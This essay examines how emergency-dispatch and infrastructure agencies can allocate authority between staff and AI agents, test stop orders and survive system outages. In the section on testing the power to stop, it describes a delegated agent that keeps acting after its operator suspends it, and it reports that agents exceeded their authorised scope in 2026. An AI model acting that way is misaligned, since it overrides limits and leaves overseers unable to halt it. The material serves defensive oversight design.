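Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later researchers usually give, the computer:

1. offers no help
2. lists all the options
3. narrows the options down to a few
4. suggests one
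5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts
7. acts, then always tells the person
8. acts, and tells the person only if asked
9. acts, and tells the person only if it decides to
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

Dispatch software that proposes sending Engine 4 and waits for the telecommunicator to press a key is at level 5. Software that sends the engine after ten seconds unless she cancels is at level 6. If she has left her desk, only the level 6 software sends an engine.

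A single level of autonomy is too coarse for a system that does several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assigned separate levels of automation to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A flood agent might read every gauge and run every forecast by itself and suggest one zone to evacuate, but have no authority to send the evacuation order. Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended that designers choose each level mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

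More human involvement doesn't always improve performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reported an older laboratory experiment in which people and software that generated options together did significantly worse than either did alone. When the software chose between options, people had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly.

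### What the levels leave out

Some researchers object that such scales leave out how people and machines depend on each other. A level shows who does a task but not what the other party must know or do for the task to succeed. For example, two centres could both run dispatching agents rated at level 6, even though only one of the agents receives radio traffic. In the other centre, the telecommunicator has to notice herself whenever the agent assigns a broken-down engine.

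Parasuraman and colleagues knew that automation changes people's work and can create new coordination demands, but their levels don't include those demands. Critics also complain that a single scale makes control look like a fixed quantity, as if any control given to the machine were taken from the person. But faster software can give people more control, for example by leaving an emergency manager more time to decide on an evacuation.

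Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of complex industrial processes, doubt that the models predict much outside the laboratory. They agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that their predictions often differ from real-life observations. The levels are still useful for writing down what an agent may do, but an agency shouldn't expect them to predict how well its staff will work with it.

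### A rule built from four questions

To decide how much authority an agent should have over one particular action, an agency can ask:

- How long is the decision window?
- Can people undo the action?
- How bad would an error be, including the error of doing nothing?
- Did anyone foresee this situation and test a rule for it?

The first question should be whether anyone foresaw the situation, because if nobody did, the answers to the other questions may be wrong too. The rest of the rule depends on whether people can notice, understand, decide and act in the time available.

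1. **Nobody foresaw the situation.** A person decides. Until then, the agent may only take small steps that people can undo, such as putting crews on standby.
2. **People foresaw it and have time to respond, but the action is irreversible or a mistake could be severe.** The agent waits for consent.
3. **People foresaw it and have time to respond, and a mistake would be minor and easy to correct.** The agent acts unless someone vetoes the action, or acts and then reports.
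4. **People foresaw it but can't respond in time.** The agent acts at once if people have tested the rule it follows and a wrong action would do much less harm than a missed one. Otherwise it is limited to the small steps in point 1.

Nobody has tested this rule as a whole, and agencies will disagree about what counts as severe. But automatic train braking in an earthquake already fits the last case, and evacuating a hospital because of a forecast fits the second when there is time to ask.

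### The rule in a flash flood

Imagine a town below a steep valley. During a storm, water reaches a road underpass five minutes after an upstream gauge passes a certain mark. Officials have 15 minutes to decide whether to evacuate, based on the times from the earlier 40-minute flood.

| Action | Window | Can people undo it? | Harm from an error | Foreseen? | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
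| Watching gauges | Continuous | Yes | A false low reading delays every later step | Mostly | The agent, within settings the emergency manager chose | It keeps watching and marks a silent gauge as unknown |
| Closing the underpass | 5 minutes | Yes | A detour or a delayed ambulance, against a driver drowning | Yes | The road engineer, by setting the water level in advance | The gate closes |
| Issuing an evacuation order | 15 minutes | Only in part | Crashes and lost trust, against people trapped at home | For streets in the flood plan | The emergency manager or the official with legal authority | The agent calls two deputies, then sends a prepared warning but no order |
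| Choosing whom to rescue first | Minutes, again and again | Often not | The person who waits may die | Rarely in detail | The rescue commander, advised by a medic | Officers in the boats decide |

The agent can watch gauges alone, but because a gauge blocked by debris may report a low level all night, someone has to decide beforehand that the agent should compare neighbouring gauges and alert the duty officer when they disagree.

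The agent may close the underpass gate on its own but should need a person's consent to open it. Wrongly closing the underpass sends drivers on a detour, while wrongly reopening it could drown someone, and there is usually no hurry to reopen. The gate also needs a sensor that stops it from coming down on a car.

For the evacuation, the agent calls the emergency manager at once, one deputy after five minutes and another after ten. If nobody has answered by the fifteenth minute, it sends a warning that officials approved before the storm, telling residents of the streets in the flood plan that water may arrive and where the high ground is. Even if nobody answers, the agent is not authorised to order anyone out, warn residents of streets outside the plan, or move hospital patients. The warning may still be wrong, and the town will have to accept that some residents will leave unnecessarily.

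People should set rescue priorities even when they decide slowly. Longo makes a similar division for drone swarms, which may search, map and detect hazards while people keep the authority to judge rescue priorities, risks to responders and exceptional cases. He cites simulated triage experiments suggesting that people stay more engaged and follow ethical rules better when AI advises them or does tasks they delegate than when it triages alone. If the commander doesn't answer, the officers on the boats should have standing permission to choose whom to rescue first instead of waiting, because they can see the water and hear people shouting.

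### Acting unless vetoed, or waiting for consent

The two defaults give the same result whenever a person answers in time and would give the same answer under both. They differ when nobody answers. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right, M the harm from failing to take a needed action, and F the harm from taking a wrong one. With no answer, the expected harm is (1 − p)F if the agent acts and pM if it waits. Acting is better when

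p > F/(F + M).

If leaving a flooding underpass open is 99 times as harmful as closing a dry one, the agent should close the underpass when no human responds and flooding is more than 1% likely. If failing to evacuate a nursing home is only three times as harmful as evacuating it unnecessarily, the threshold rises to 25%. This calculation requires a reliable probability estimate, which an agency is least likely to have in an unforeseen situation. It also measures a detour and a death on the same scale, which a town council may reasonably refuse to do.

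The default matters more when people often fail to answer in time. In the earlier queueing example, about 46% of recommendations would wait more than ten minutes for a reviewer with a workload of 0.9, so the default would apply to them if the limit were ten minutes.

Under a veto default, the agent acts unless a reviewer objects, so silence counts as approval even if the reviewer was on another call or never saw the message. The agency has then taken an action that no person chose, though someone reading the log may think otherwise. Under a consent default, the agent waits for approval, and the time to act can run out while a correct recommendation sits in a queue. Reviewers with a long queue may also start approving requests unread, which is harder to notice than a delay.

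Either default works better if people can see which one applies. FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation agency's design standard, requires an automated system to give users enough information about its operating mode, intent, function and output. A dispatch screen could meet this requirement with a line such as "Engine 4 leaves in ten seconds unless you cancel".

### Four modes for critical infrastructure

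Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a broader scheme for embodied AI (robots, drones and other AI systems that act physically) in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. They argue that AI handles the kinds of variation found in its training data but struggles with cascading failures and unforeseen events, so they recommend "bounded autonomy" with four modes of oversight.

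| Mode | What people do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Build in safety limits and fallbacks, but take no routine part | Routine operation, and actions too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override or take back control if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
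| Human in command | Set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery and large failures |

In the last mode, a person in command decides what the system is for and where it must stop but doesn't approve each action, much as an incident commander sets objectives and lets the operations chief pursue them.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to switch between modes or run several at once, depending on the function. The choice should depend on the task's complexity and risk, the consequences of an error, the speed required, the law and the operator's mental workload. Drawing on recent international technical standards, they accept more autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. They don't describe how a switch should work, who starts it, or what happens if the person due to take over isn't ready.

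Emergency services could adapt the briefing and radio announcement they already use to transfer command. Applied to the flood agent, a switch might go like this:

1. A gauge passes the highest level in the flood plan, which the emergency manager chose in advance as the trigger.
2. The agent stops starting new actions, keeps the underpass closed and alerts the manager.
3. It lists what it has done, what is still in progress and what it doesn't know.
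4. The manager confirms that she has control, and the system announces the new mode to everyone who works with it.
5. If she doesn't confirm within two minutes, the alert goes to her deputy, and the agent stays within its narrower limits.

The proposal's sector table is less useful for a flood. For transport, it recommends a human on the loop for routine supervision and a human in the loop or in command in emergencies. Read literally, this would require approval to operate the underpass gate in a storm, when staff are busiest and have only five minutes to act. The general criteria, however, allow full automation for time-critical tasks. An agency should therefore choose a mode for each action, as the flood table does, rather than for a whole sector.

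Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that switching to people in a crisis also has a drawback, because stress and too much information impair human judgement just when the situation goes beyond what the AI was trained for. They recommend exercises and simulation training, but their paper is a conceptual argument and does not test the four modes.

### Shifting control by the operator's mental state

Another approach is adaptive autonomy, in which software moves tasks between the operator and the machine as the operator's condition changes. Sensors measure signals such as brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movement, which the software uses to estimate whether the operator is overloaded, tired or inattentive.

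Much of the earlier work concerned air traffic controllers. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* used electrical activity in the brain to decide when a controller needed more help. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* estimated vigilance instead of workload, using brain activity and eye movements, and adjusted the level of automation accordingly. A system that confused overload with boredom would make things worse for dispatchers, who may need fewer tasks when overloaded and more when bored.

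A person or a computer must also have the power to start the shift. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* distinguishes systems in which the operator has this power, those in which the computer has it, and those in which each can make suggestions for the other to approve. With shared authority, an operator too busy to do her work may also be too busy to respond to a suggestion that she hand some of it over, so this arrangement may be less safe than it sounds.

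*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports mixed results from a laboratory study in which people operated a robot remotely with both hands. Participants whose assistance adapted to their state reported fewer negative feelings during one task than a comparison group, and the adaptive help did not undermine their sense of being in control. However, they were slightly less satisfied overall, which the researchers attribute to short sessions that gave the system little time to adjust to each person. The researchers also warn that operators who are unaware of a shift in control can briefly struggle against the assistant.

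Longo raises four concerns about adaptive autonomy. One is that employers will use fatigue data against staff, who can't easily refuse to wear the sensors in a hierarchical service. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work from such data, except for medical and safety purposes, but it doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

He also worries about unequal transparency. The system learns more and more about the operator, but she may not know why it took a task away or which reading triggered the decision. She could then rely on the system too much, or lose track of the situation and be unable to step in.

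The moral deskilling he describes could be more serious in an emergency service. People develop practical judgement by dealing with difficult cases, which are also the cases most likely to overload them. If the system always handles those cases, a rescue commander could spend years responsible for decisions she has rarely made herself.

The remaining concern is that models trained on other people may misread signals from neurodivergent and disabled operators as stress or inattention. The system might then take work away from a capable dispatcher, or her employer might question her fitness for the job.

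Longo gives reasons to expect these harms but doesn't measure how often they occur. Rules could limit some of them. For instance, a centre could delete the readings at the end of each shift and let operators see and reverse every change. The deskilling would be harder to prevent, because it results from the system working as intended.

Overload also doesn't justify delegating everything. An overloaded operator needs longer to answer, but her workload doesn't change whether an action can be reversed or whether a situation was foreseen. The system could take over the gauges and the underpass for her, but evacuation requests should go to another person.

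### Testing the power to stop

Limits on an agent are of little use unless someone can enforce them. The Eurasia Review defence op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes demonstrating under stress that an agent can be stopped. It imagines a military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority after finding bad data. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

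The same could happen in the flood. The emergency manager learns that a gauge is faulty and orders the agent to stop. Her dashboard shows "suspended", but 4,000 text messages are still in a phone company's queue, and a routing agent that received the forecast earlier is still sending drivers away from a dry road.

A stop order passes the test only if it reaches every delegated process and every queued job before their effects become irreversible. In terms of time,

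time to detect the problem + time to decide + time for the order to reach the slowest process + time to confirm < decision window.

Confirmation that the agent has stopped has to come from the systems that carry out its actions, such as the phone company's log and the road-sign controller. The agent's own report isn't enough. Average stopping times can also mislead. Suppose the window is two minutes, and the whole sequence takes 20 seconds in nine drills and six minutes in the tenth, when the text queue is full. The average is 54 seconds, which looks safe, but the stop comes too late in the drill most like a real storm.

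An op-ed in Eurasia Review distinguishes three findings. If an agent exceeded its limits, it violated a boundary. If people then couldn't contain its actions in time, operational control failed. If the records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the op-ed argues that the organisation should narrow the agent's permissions until it can show that they are still justified and enforceable. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their own agents had exceeded their authorised scope, so an emergency service can't assume that a product will stay within its limits.

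Narrowing an agent's permissions has drawbacks in a civil emergency too. If the flood agent's logs disappear during the storm, the town could let it keep closing underpasses, because a wrong closure does little harm, but withdraw its power to send warnings.

The test should also cover what happens to unfinished tasks when the agent is stopped. Stopping a phone agent could cut off forty callers, and stopping the flood agent could leave a gate half lowered. The stop order needs to put each task into a safe state and pass it to staff who can still do the work manually. Longo suggests asking developers what a swarm keeps doing when it loses its link to the operator. A stop order can't reach the swarm then, so someone must set a limit before take-off, such as having each drone return after five minutes without contact.

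### Introducing an agent in phases

An agency rarely knows at first how much authority an agent can handle. Ramos, the police chief, recommends introducing AI in 911 centres gradually, so that agencies can test it and build confidence at each stage before expanding its role. He bases his argument partly on panels of police professionals and community members held in May 2025. Panel members worried about system failures, misinterpreted information, cyberattacks and whether callers would trust a computerised voice, but many concluded that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Their opinions do not show how well a phased introduction works.

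The delegation rule suggests one possible order of phases:

1. The agent processes recorded calls, and staff compare its choices with what happened.
2. It makes suggestions on live calls.
3. It acts with consent.
4. It acts unless vetoed, but only in foreseen situations and on actions that people can undo.
5. It acts and reports afterwards, within the same limits.

San Diego's sheriff's office also extended its phone agent's hours in steps. Changing the hours and the permissions separately makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

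A trial without serious errors can justify less delegation than it seems to. If an agent makes no serious errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 5,000 calls without a serious error, the rate could be as high as 0.06%, or up to 360 serious errors a year in a centre that handles 600,000 non-emergency calls annually. The calculation also assumes that later calls resemble the test calls, which they won't during a disaster.

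Ramos expects dispatchers to become supervisors who intervene in complex or high-risk situations while AI handles routine tasks. Each phase of delegation would then give them less practice on ordinary calls and leave them with a higher proportion of difficult ones. In every phase, a centre should measure whether its supervisors still correct more errors than they introduce, and be ready to return to the previous phase if they don't.

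Evidence from earlier phases may also no longer apply after an update. Eurasia Review argues that a new model, an added tool, a wider permission or a change in delegation should trigger a reassessment before the agent's authority grows. A centre could test a phone agent after each update by replaying a fixed set of difficult calls, including calls about car crashes where nobody says "emergency".

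### How permissions widen in a surge

Agencies feel pressure to skip phases during a disaster. With 200 callers waiting, a supervisor may let the agent close incidents without approval, planning to restore the setting in the morning. By then a different shift is on duty, and nobody remembers that the permission was temporary.

An agent's authority can also grow in practice without any change to its written permissions. Suppose a dispatching agent carries out each proposal unless someone vetoes it. On a normal evening it makes ten proposals an hour and staff review 95% of them in time, so it acts without review about once every two hours. In a storm it makes 60 an hour and staff can review only 40% in time, so it acts without review 36 times an hour, or 72 times as often.

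A surge also makes the agent's information worse, because gauges fail, callers contradict one another and the situation becomes less like anything people have tested. Eurasia Review proposes narrowing a system's permission to take actions that depend on a critical input when the system can no longer establish that the input is reliable. The agency therefore has the strongest reason to restrict the agent during a surge, when staff most want to give it more work.

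An agency can partly resolve this conflict by writing surge permissions in advance. During a surge, the agent might take over more calls about power cuts and road closures, where the answers are known and mistakes are easy to correct. It would get no new authority over evacuation or rescue. One named person would turn the permissions on, and they would expire after four hours unless that person checked recent errors and renewed them. The agency could also cap the number of unreviewed actions per hour. Once the agent reached the cap, it would have to wait for consent before acting again, and the incident commander would learn that the centre needs more people.

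## Keeping the response going when the AI fails

Permissions and stop orders matter only while the agent is running. A centre also has to plan for the agent stopping, or continuing to run but getting most things wrong. How well the centre copes depends on its resilience, which is a team's capacity to keep working, adapt and recover when something it relies on fails.

### Why a reliable agent isn't enough

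An agent is reliable if it seldom fails under normal conditions. It is robust if it also keeps working through disturbances its designers expected, such as a noisy phone line. Resilience concerns what the whole team does when the agent fails anyway. A phone agent that works 99.9% of the time still fails for almost nine hours a year. If the staff have forgotten how to work without it, those hours could do more harm than the failures of a less reliable agent that broke down often enough to keep them in practice.

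*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness. A brittle system performs well up to some limit and then collapses. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch past that limit when something unexpected happens, by finding new resources or changing priorities, as a hospital emergency department has to do after a mass casualty event. Woods argues that every system has such a limit, because resources are finite, and that the people in charge tend to overestimate how far away it is.

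Woods suggests watching for saturation, the point at which current events leave a team no capacity to respond to the next one. Two telecommunicators who are both on the phone look productive, but neither can take another call. A saturated team can fall further behind as problems multiply. Woods describes two other ways a system can break down. People can each do their own job sensibly while making everyone else's harder, or they can keep following a plan after the evidence no longer supports it.

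Erik Hollnagel (2010) divides resilience into four abilities: responding to regular and irregular conditions, monitoring short-term developments, learning from past events, and anticipating long-term threats and opportunities. Suppose a centre's AI phone agent fails. The centre responds by moving two people to the non-emergency line. If it was monitoring well, someone noticed an hour earlier that the agent was transferring twice as many calls as usual. If it learned from the last outage, its paper forms now have a space for the caller's number, which they lacked then. If it anticipates well, it has asked the vendor not to replace the software during the flood season.

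Hollnagel holds that a system lacking any one of these abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at the others. That seems too strict for a single night, since a centre that learns slowly can still respond well. It is more convincing over several years, because such a centre will probably suffer the same outage twice. *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020), which describes a pilot programme for assessing the four abilities, reports a more cautious view among researchers, that organisations can't be resilient but can have the potential to perform resiliently. Past accidents are a poor guide to that potential, since a centre with no outages in five years may have been lucky. *RAG*, the epilogue to the book *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, argues that counting accidents can't measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does.

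### The cost of an outage in calls

Once an outage has happened, a centre can measure how much work it lost. If N is the normal rate of work and P(t) the actual rate at time t, the loss is

loss = ∫ (N − P(t)) dt,

which is the area between normal and actual performance on a graph. The engineer Michel Bruneau and his colleagues made this kind of measure well known in 2003, in work on earthquakes.

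In a hypothetical example, two centres that each handle 100 calls an hour lose their AI. The first centre drops to 40 calls an hour for two hours, then returns to 100 at a steady rate over the third hour. The second centre, which practises manual work, drops to 70 for half an hour and returns to 100 at a steady rate over the next half hour.

| Team | Loss before recovery | Loss during recovery | Total |
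|---|---|---|---|
| Unpractised | 60 × 2 = 120 | ½ × 60 × 1 = 30 | 150 calls |
| Practised | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | ½ × 30 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 22.5 calls |

The unpractised team's rate falls twice as far below normal, but it loses almost seven times as much work because the disruption also lasts longer. Over the three hours it does 50% of its normal work, compared with 92.5% for the other team. Over a whole day even the unpractised team would do almost 94% of its normal work, so a percentage means little unless the centre also states the period it covers.

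The measure doesn't show which calls the centre lost. The unpractised team's 150 lost calls might all have been noise complaints, while the practised team's 22 might have included a cardiac arrest. A centre could give urgent calls more weight, although someone would have to choose the weights. The measure also treats a caller who waited ten minutes like one who gave up, and it counts an ambulance sent to the wrong street as work done. Late ambulances can even improve the result, because people ring again and a centre that answers all the repeat calls appears to be handling more work than usual.

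Normal performance also differs between centres. A centre that never bought the AI and always handles 70 calls an hour loses no capacity when the AI fails elsewhere, but its callers may be worse off all year than callers to centres that have it.

### A stress test for people who rely on AI

When an agent crashes, staff know they have to take over, but an agent that starts giving bad advice may still look normal. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, November 2026) proposes a stress test for this second kind of failure.

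The experimenter first measures how well people do a task, then makes the AI worse in a controlled way. In one version, people get a run of mostly good advice, then mostly bad advice. In the other, they get isolated wrong recommendations among correct ones, and they answer before and after seeing each recommendation.

In the first version, Liu compares people's performance after the change with their performance before it. He reports the deepest drop, the average loss over the period (using the same area as the call calculation) and how long people take to recover. In the second, he measures how much accuracy changes between the first and final answers, using only cases where the AI was wrong. Experimenters also have to report how people do when the AI is right, because otherwise someone who ignored all advice would look perfectly resilient.

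Liu applied the measures to existing data from five experiments in which 1,074 people played chess, judged art, assessed skin conditions, planned trips or solved logic problems. None of these was an emergency task.

The chess experiment comes closest to an agent that goes wrong during a shift. For one group, the AI's advice dropped from 80% correct to 20% correct after 20 trials. These players chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The accuracy of their first answers, given before they saw the advice, barely changed, so they could still play as well as before but switched to worse moves after seeing the advice. Only four of the 48 players with a usable baseline recovered to 90% of their earlier level.

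Experience may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In the dermatology study, whose participants averaged 15.5 years in the field, wrong advice reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. Among non-experts judging art, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. But the tasks differed, so we can't attribute the smaller drop to experience. In the logic experiment, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it better, but it did not make participants more accurate when the AI was wrong. A dispatch centre therefore shouldn't assume that staff who understand their limits will resist bad advice.

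These results show that the measures respond when the AI gets worse, but the results can't predict how a control room would cope. The chess players had only ten trials to adapt, and Liu developed his method while looking at the same data. The test also covers only bad advice, not a complete loss of the AI. A centre could adapt the test by replaying old calls and switching the software to an outdated street map after an hour. It should test whole shifts as well as individuals because, as Liu points out, a shared model can give everyone the same wrong recommendation at once.

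### How one weakness leads to another

People may be badly placed to notice such a failure because of decisions their managers made years earlier. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper from August 2026, trace problems through four stages: dividing up the tasks, working with the AI, getting feedback and long-term adoption. They group the risks into six clusters:

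- trusting the AI too much or too little
- mental overload
- unclear accountability
- loss of human skill
- AI that pursues the wrong goal
- anxiety and stress about the technology.

Their main argument is that these risks feed one another. In a dispatch centre, it might happen like this:

1. The centre installs three agents. One takes the call, one sets its priority and one proposes a crew. A single telecommunicator has to check all three, which overloads her.
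2. To keep up, she approves anything that looks normal. This is automation bias, but it began with her workload.
3. Nobody tells her when a call she approved turns out to have had the wrong priority, so her trust in the agents grows.
4. After two years she rarely works out a location from a caller's description, and her newer colleagues have never done it.
5. One evening a faulty map update moves Mill Road to the wrong side of the river. The first agent records the wrong place, and the third picks the crew nearest to it. She sees nothing odd, because the agents agree with each other.
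6. A crew radios that there is no fire. She switches the agents off, and the shift has to find the caller with skills it has mostly lost. Afterwards the vendor blames the map supplier, and the director blames the telecommunicator.

A fix at one step can make another worse. If the director made her type a reason for every approval, she might read more carefully but would fall further behind. Ahmed and colleagues make the same point about detailed explanations, which can tire people and push them back towards accepting whatever the AI suggests. Fewer proposals at the first step would probably help more, because that would also ease several later problems.

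The taxonomy helps in deciding what to look for, but it synthesizes other research, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of the links are largely untested. It has six broad clusters with arrows between them, so almost any failure could be made to fit afterwards. A well-documented case is better evidence that small errors can build on one another in a control room.

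### London, October 1992

In 1992, before modern AI, the London Ambulance Service tried to automate most of its dispatching with conventional software. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) explains in detail how the attempt failed.

Staff had been writing each call on a paper form and finding the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the forms to a collection point, and allocators then chose an ambulance. The process was slow, and the service was missing national targets for response times. Its managers wanted the computer to propose an ambulance for most calls and the call-taker to send it, leaving only the hardest cases to a human allocator. No other emergency service in the UK had automated so much of its dispatching.

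They also wanted to introduce the whole system in one step. They told bidders that the deadline of 8 January 1992 was not negotiable, then accepted the lowest tender. A small software company with no experience of similar systems led the work. When the deadline came, only part of the system was ready. For months, staff used that part alongside printed copies of each call and corrected its proposals themselves.

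At 7 am on Monday 26 October, the service switched to the full system. Managers took away the paper records, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators they had worked beside. Staff could use only the ambulances the computer proposed. The software still had 81 known faults, two of them severe by the service's own definition.

The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It didn't get it. Radio coverage had gaps, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle. While calls were few, staff could cope. As the morning got busier, several problems began to reinforce one another:

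1. The computer lost track of ambulances. It sent two to one patient, or chose one that was further away than necessary.
2. With fewer ambulances that it believed to be free, it took longer to find one for the next patient.
3. It produced error messages faster than staff could clear them. Uncleared messages generated more messages, slowed the system and pushed older ones off the top of the screen.
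4. Patients who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call-takers, and the average time before someone answered peaked at about ten minutes.
5. Frustrated crews may have become less careful about reporting their status, which would have made the computer's information even worse.

Some attempts to help probably made things worse. Managers had told crews to keep voice radio to a minimum, so nobody corrected the wrong allocations. At one point staff cleared the queue of error messages to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. When an allocator selected an ambulance on the screen, it became unavailable to everyone else, even if she hadn't yet sent it. This is an example of what Woods means by people working at cross-purposes.

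The inquiry team concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on those two days. It had done what its designers intended, but the design was wrong. Demand was not exceptional either, as the service carried fewer patients than on an average October day. Staff lost control gradually, without a crash that would have shown them they should switch to another way of working. On the afternoon of 27 October they went back to taking calls on the computer, printing them out and asking the nearest ambulance station which crew to send. The service also put more call-takers on each shift. This worked reasonably well for a week.

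It is unclear how many people the failure harmed. *Safety failure*, an account on the website of Cambridge University's computer laboratory, repeats the belief that about 20 people died, but this is not a count. The inquiry team stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, though a court may be unable to tell whether a patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner.

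### When the system stops altogether

Shortly after 2 am on 4 November 1992, London's ambulance dispatch system crashed. It had run out of memory because of code a programmer had left in three weeks earlier, which used up a little each time an ambulance set out. The backup server didn't take over. Its designers had specified it for the paperless system, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service was now using. Staff listened to the tapes to make sure they had every call, then worked on paper and sent crews by radio and phone, with little disruption.

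This complete crash apparently did much less harm than the October failure, in which the computer kept running. It came at a quiet hour, and it was obvious. The staff had also spent the previous week making many of the decisions themselves.

The same service fared worse on New Year's Day 2017, when its newer dispatch system failed half an hour after midnight. According to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), an upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the software from clearing deleted data properly, and on a busy night this used up all its computing capacity. Staff had trained regularly on the paper system, but it couldn't keep up with demand on New Year's Day, when the service gets over 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 am instead of the usual 700 to 800. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too, and other emergency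 services had to answer 494 calls.

Technicians had the software running again within 90 minutes, but full recovery took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records while new calls kept coming in. One patient who died may have waited longer for treatment because of the outage and the number of calls. In April 2017, the service returned to paper overnight for planned maintenance, stayed on it until 1:30 pm, and reported no measurable delays. A manual system can thus work on an ordinary morning but fail on the busiest night of the year.

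In October 2026, an outage in Oakland, California, compromised the police dispatch system and both of its fallbacks. KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* reports that the system froze at 8:30 pm after damage to fibre-optic and copper lines, which police were investigating as a possible crime. By 9:45 pm, the department was transferring 911 calls to the county sheriff's centre and the fire department's dispatchers. Oakland's dispatchers went to work alongside the county's, but they could take only the most urgent calls. A sheriff's sergeant said there had been no reports of delays, which is reassuring about urgent calls but is little evidence about the calls they had to leave.

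London's fallback in 2017 worked but was too slow, while Oakland's own fallbacks failed along with the main system. Oakland's dispatchers could carry on because another centre had desks and working phones. In a regional disaster, that centre might not have had any to spare.

Other outages in 2026 each removed a different part of the service:

- In February, 911 call handling for the Los Angeles County sheriff went down for about 13 hours. Los Angeles Times' *911 system goes down across L.A. County Sheriff's Department areas overnight* (2026) reports that calls went to patrol stations' business lines, and that the department neither owned nor maintained the failed system.
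- In June, parts of Washington State had a partial failure. Pierce County dispatchers could see calls coming in but not the caller's details or location, according to KIRO 7's *911 service restored after Washington experiences statewide outage* (2026).
- In September, Atlanta lost much of its ability to take calls and send crews. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta 911 is down* passed on official advice to go straight to a hospital, police precinct or fire station, which is little use to someone who can't move.

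None of these reports attributes a failure to an AI agent. But agents depend on the same phone lines, location data and outside companies, so an agent can fail when any of these does, or because of a fault in the agent itself.

### Four ways to prepare

The first measure is to make essential tools work offline. Ambulance clinicians have asked for tools whose core functions work without a connection. A dispatch centre also needs local copies of its maps, phone numbers and open incidents. If it prints the list of incidents every 15 minutes, it can lose at most 15 minutes of records in a crash. It should then disconnect the building for an hour to find out what still works, since Oakland's experience suggests that listing two backups in a plan is little evidence that they will work.

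A backup helps much less if the same event can disable both it and the main system. Suppose a main line and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each line's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a digger cutting through both cables, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

Another measure is to drill staff in working without the computer. After the 2017 outage, reviewers asked London's ambulance service to give regular refresher training to crews as well as control-room staff, because a control room working on paper depends on what crews report. They also recommended cards listing the essential fields on each form, and having supervisors check the forms during an outage. A separate recommendation was to take the computer down for maintenance about 2.5 times a year, so that each of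 the service's five shifts would work without it once every two years.

That would give each shift only a little real practice. In a US centre that loses 30% of its dispatchers a year, only about half of those who took part in one exercise would still be there for the next (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Even at 15% turnover, more than a quarter would have left. Drills therefore need to be more frequent than an agency might expect, and some should simulate the call volume of a storm. The centre can use the loss calculation to compare drills, provided it also checks how many calls went to the wrong place.

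Skill loss is harder to detect than turnover. Ahmed and colleagues note that most research on human-AI collaboration consists of short laboratory studies, while skill loss may take months or years. A centre can track its own staff's skills by having each telecommunicator handle a few simulated calls a month without the AI. New staff should learn the manual method before they use the AI, so that they can fall back on it if the AI fails.

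People also need independent sources of information, or they can't tell when the agent is wrong. In October 1992 the service removed its paper records and restricted voice radio on the same day, so staff had almost no picture of the fleet except the computer's. A centre with a dispatching agent should keep crews' radio reports separate from the agent's map and compare a few of them with it every hour. Telecommunicators should still ask callers where they are, even when the screen shows a location. A second AI model is a weak check if it uses the same map.

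Finally, the agent should hand work back to staff in stages. In October 1992, staff in London regained control by choosing ambulances themselves again, because the automated choice did not work. They kept the computerised call-taking, which was mostly reliable. A centre can plan such stages beforehand. For example, if unresolved errors exceed what staff can clear in ten minutes, the agent stops sending crews and only suggests which to send. If errors keep growing, staff take over the choice completely. The trigger should be a sign of approaching saturation, because a system may keep running while it fails. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI in unfamiliar conditions may repeat earlier responses or behave erratically, as well as stop acting.

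Returning work to the agent needs the same care. If it restarts before staff have entered the paper records, it may send a second ambulance to patients who already have one. At first, it should only make suggestions while staff compare its list of incidents with theirs. In London, recovery took four hours after the software had restarted, which shows that returning to normal can take longer than the repair.

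### Fewer staff, less spare capacity

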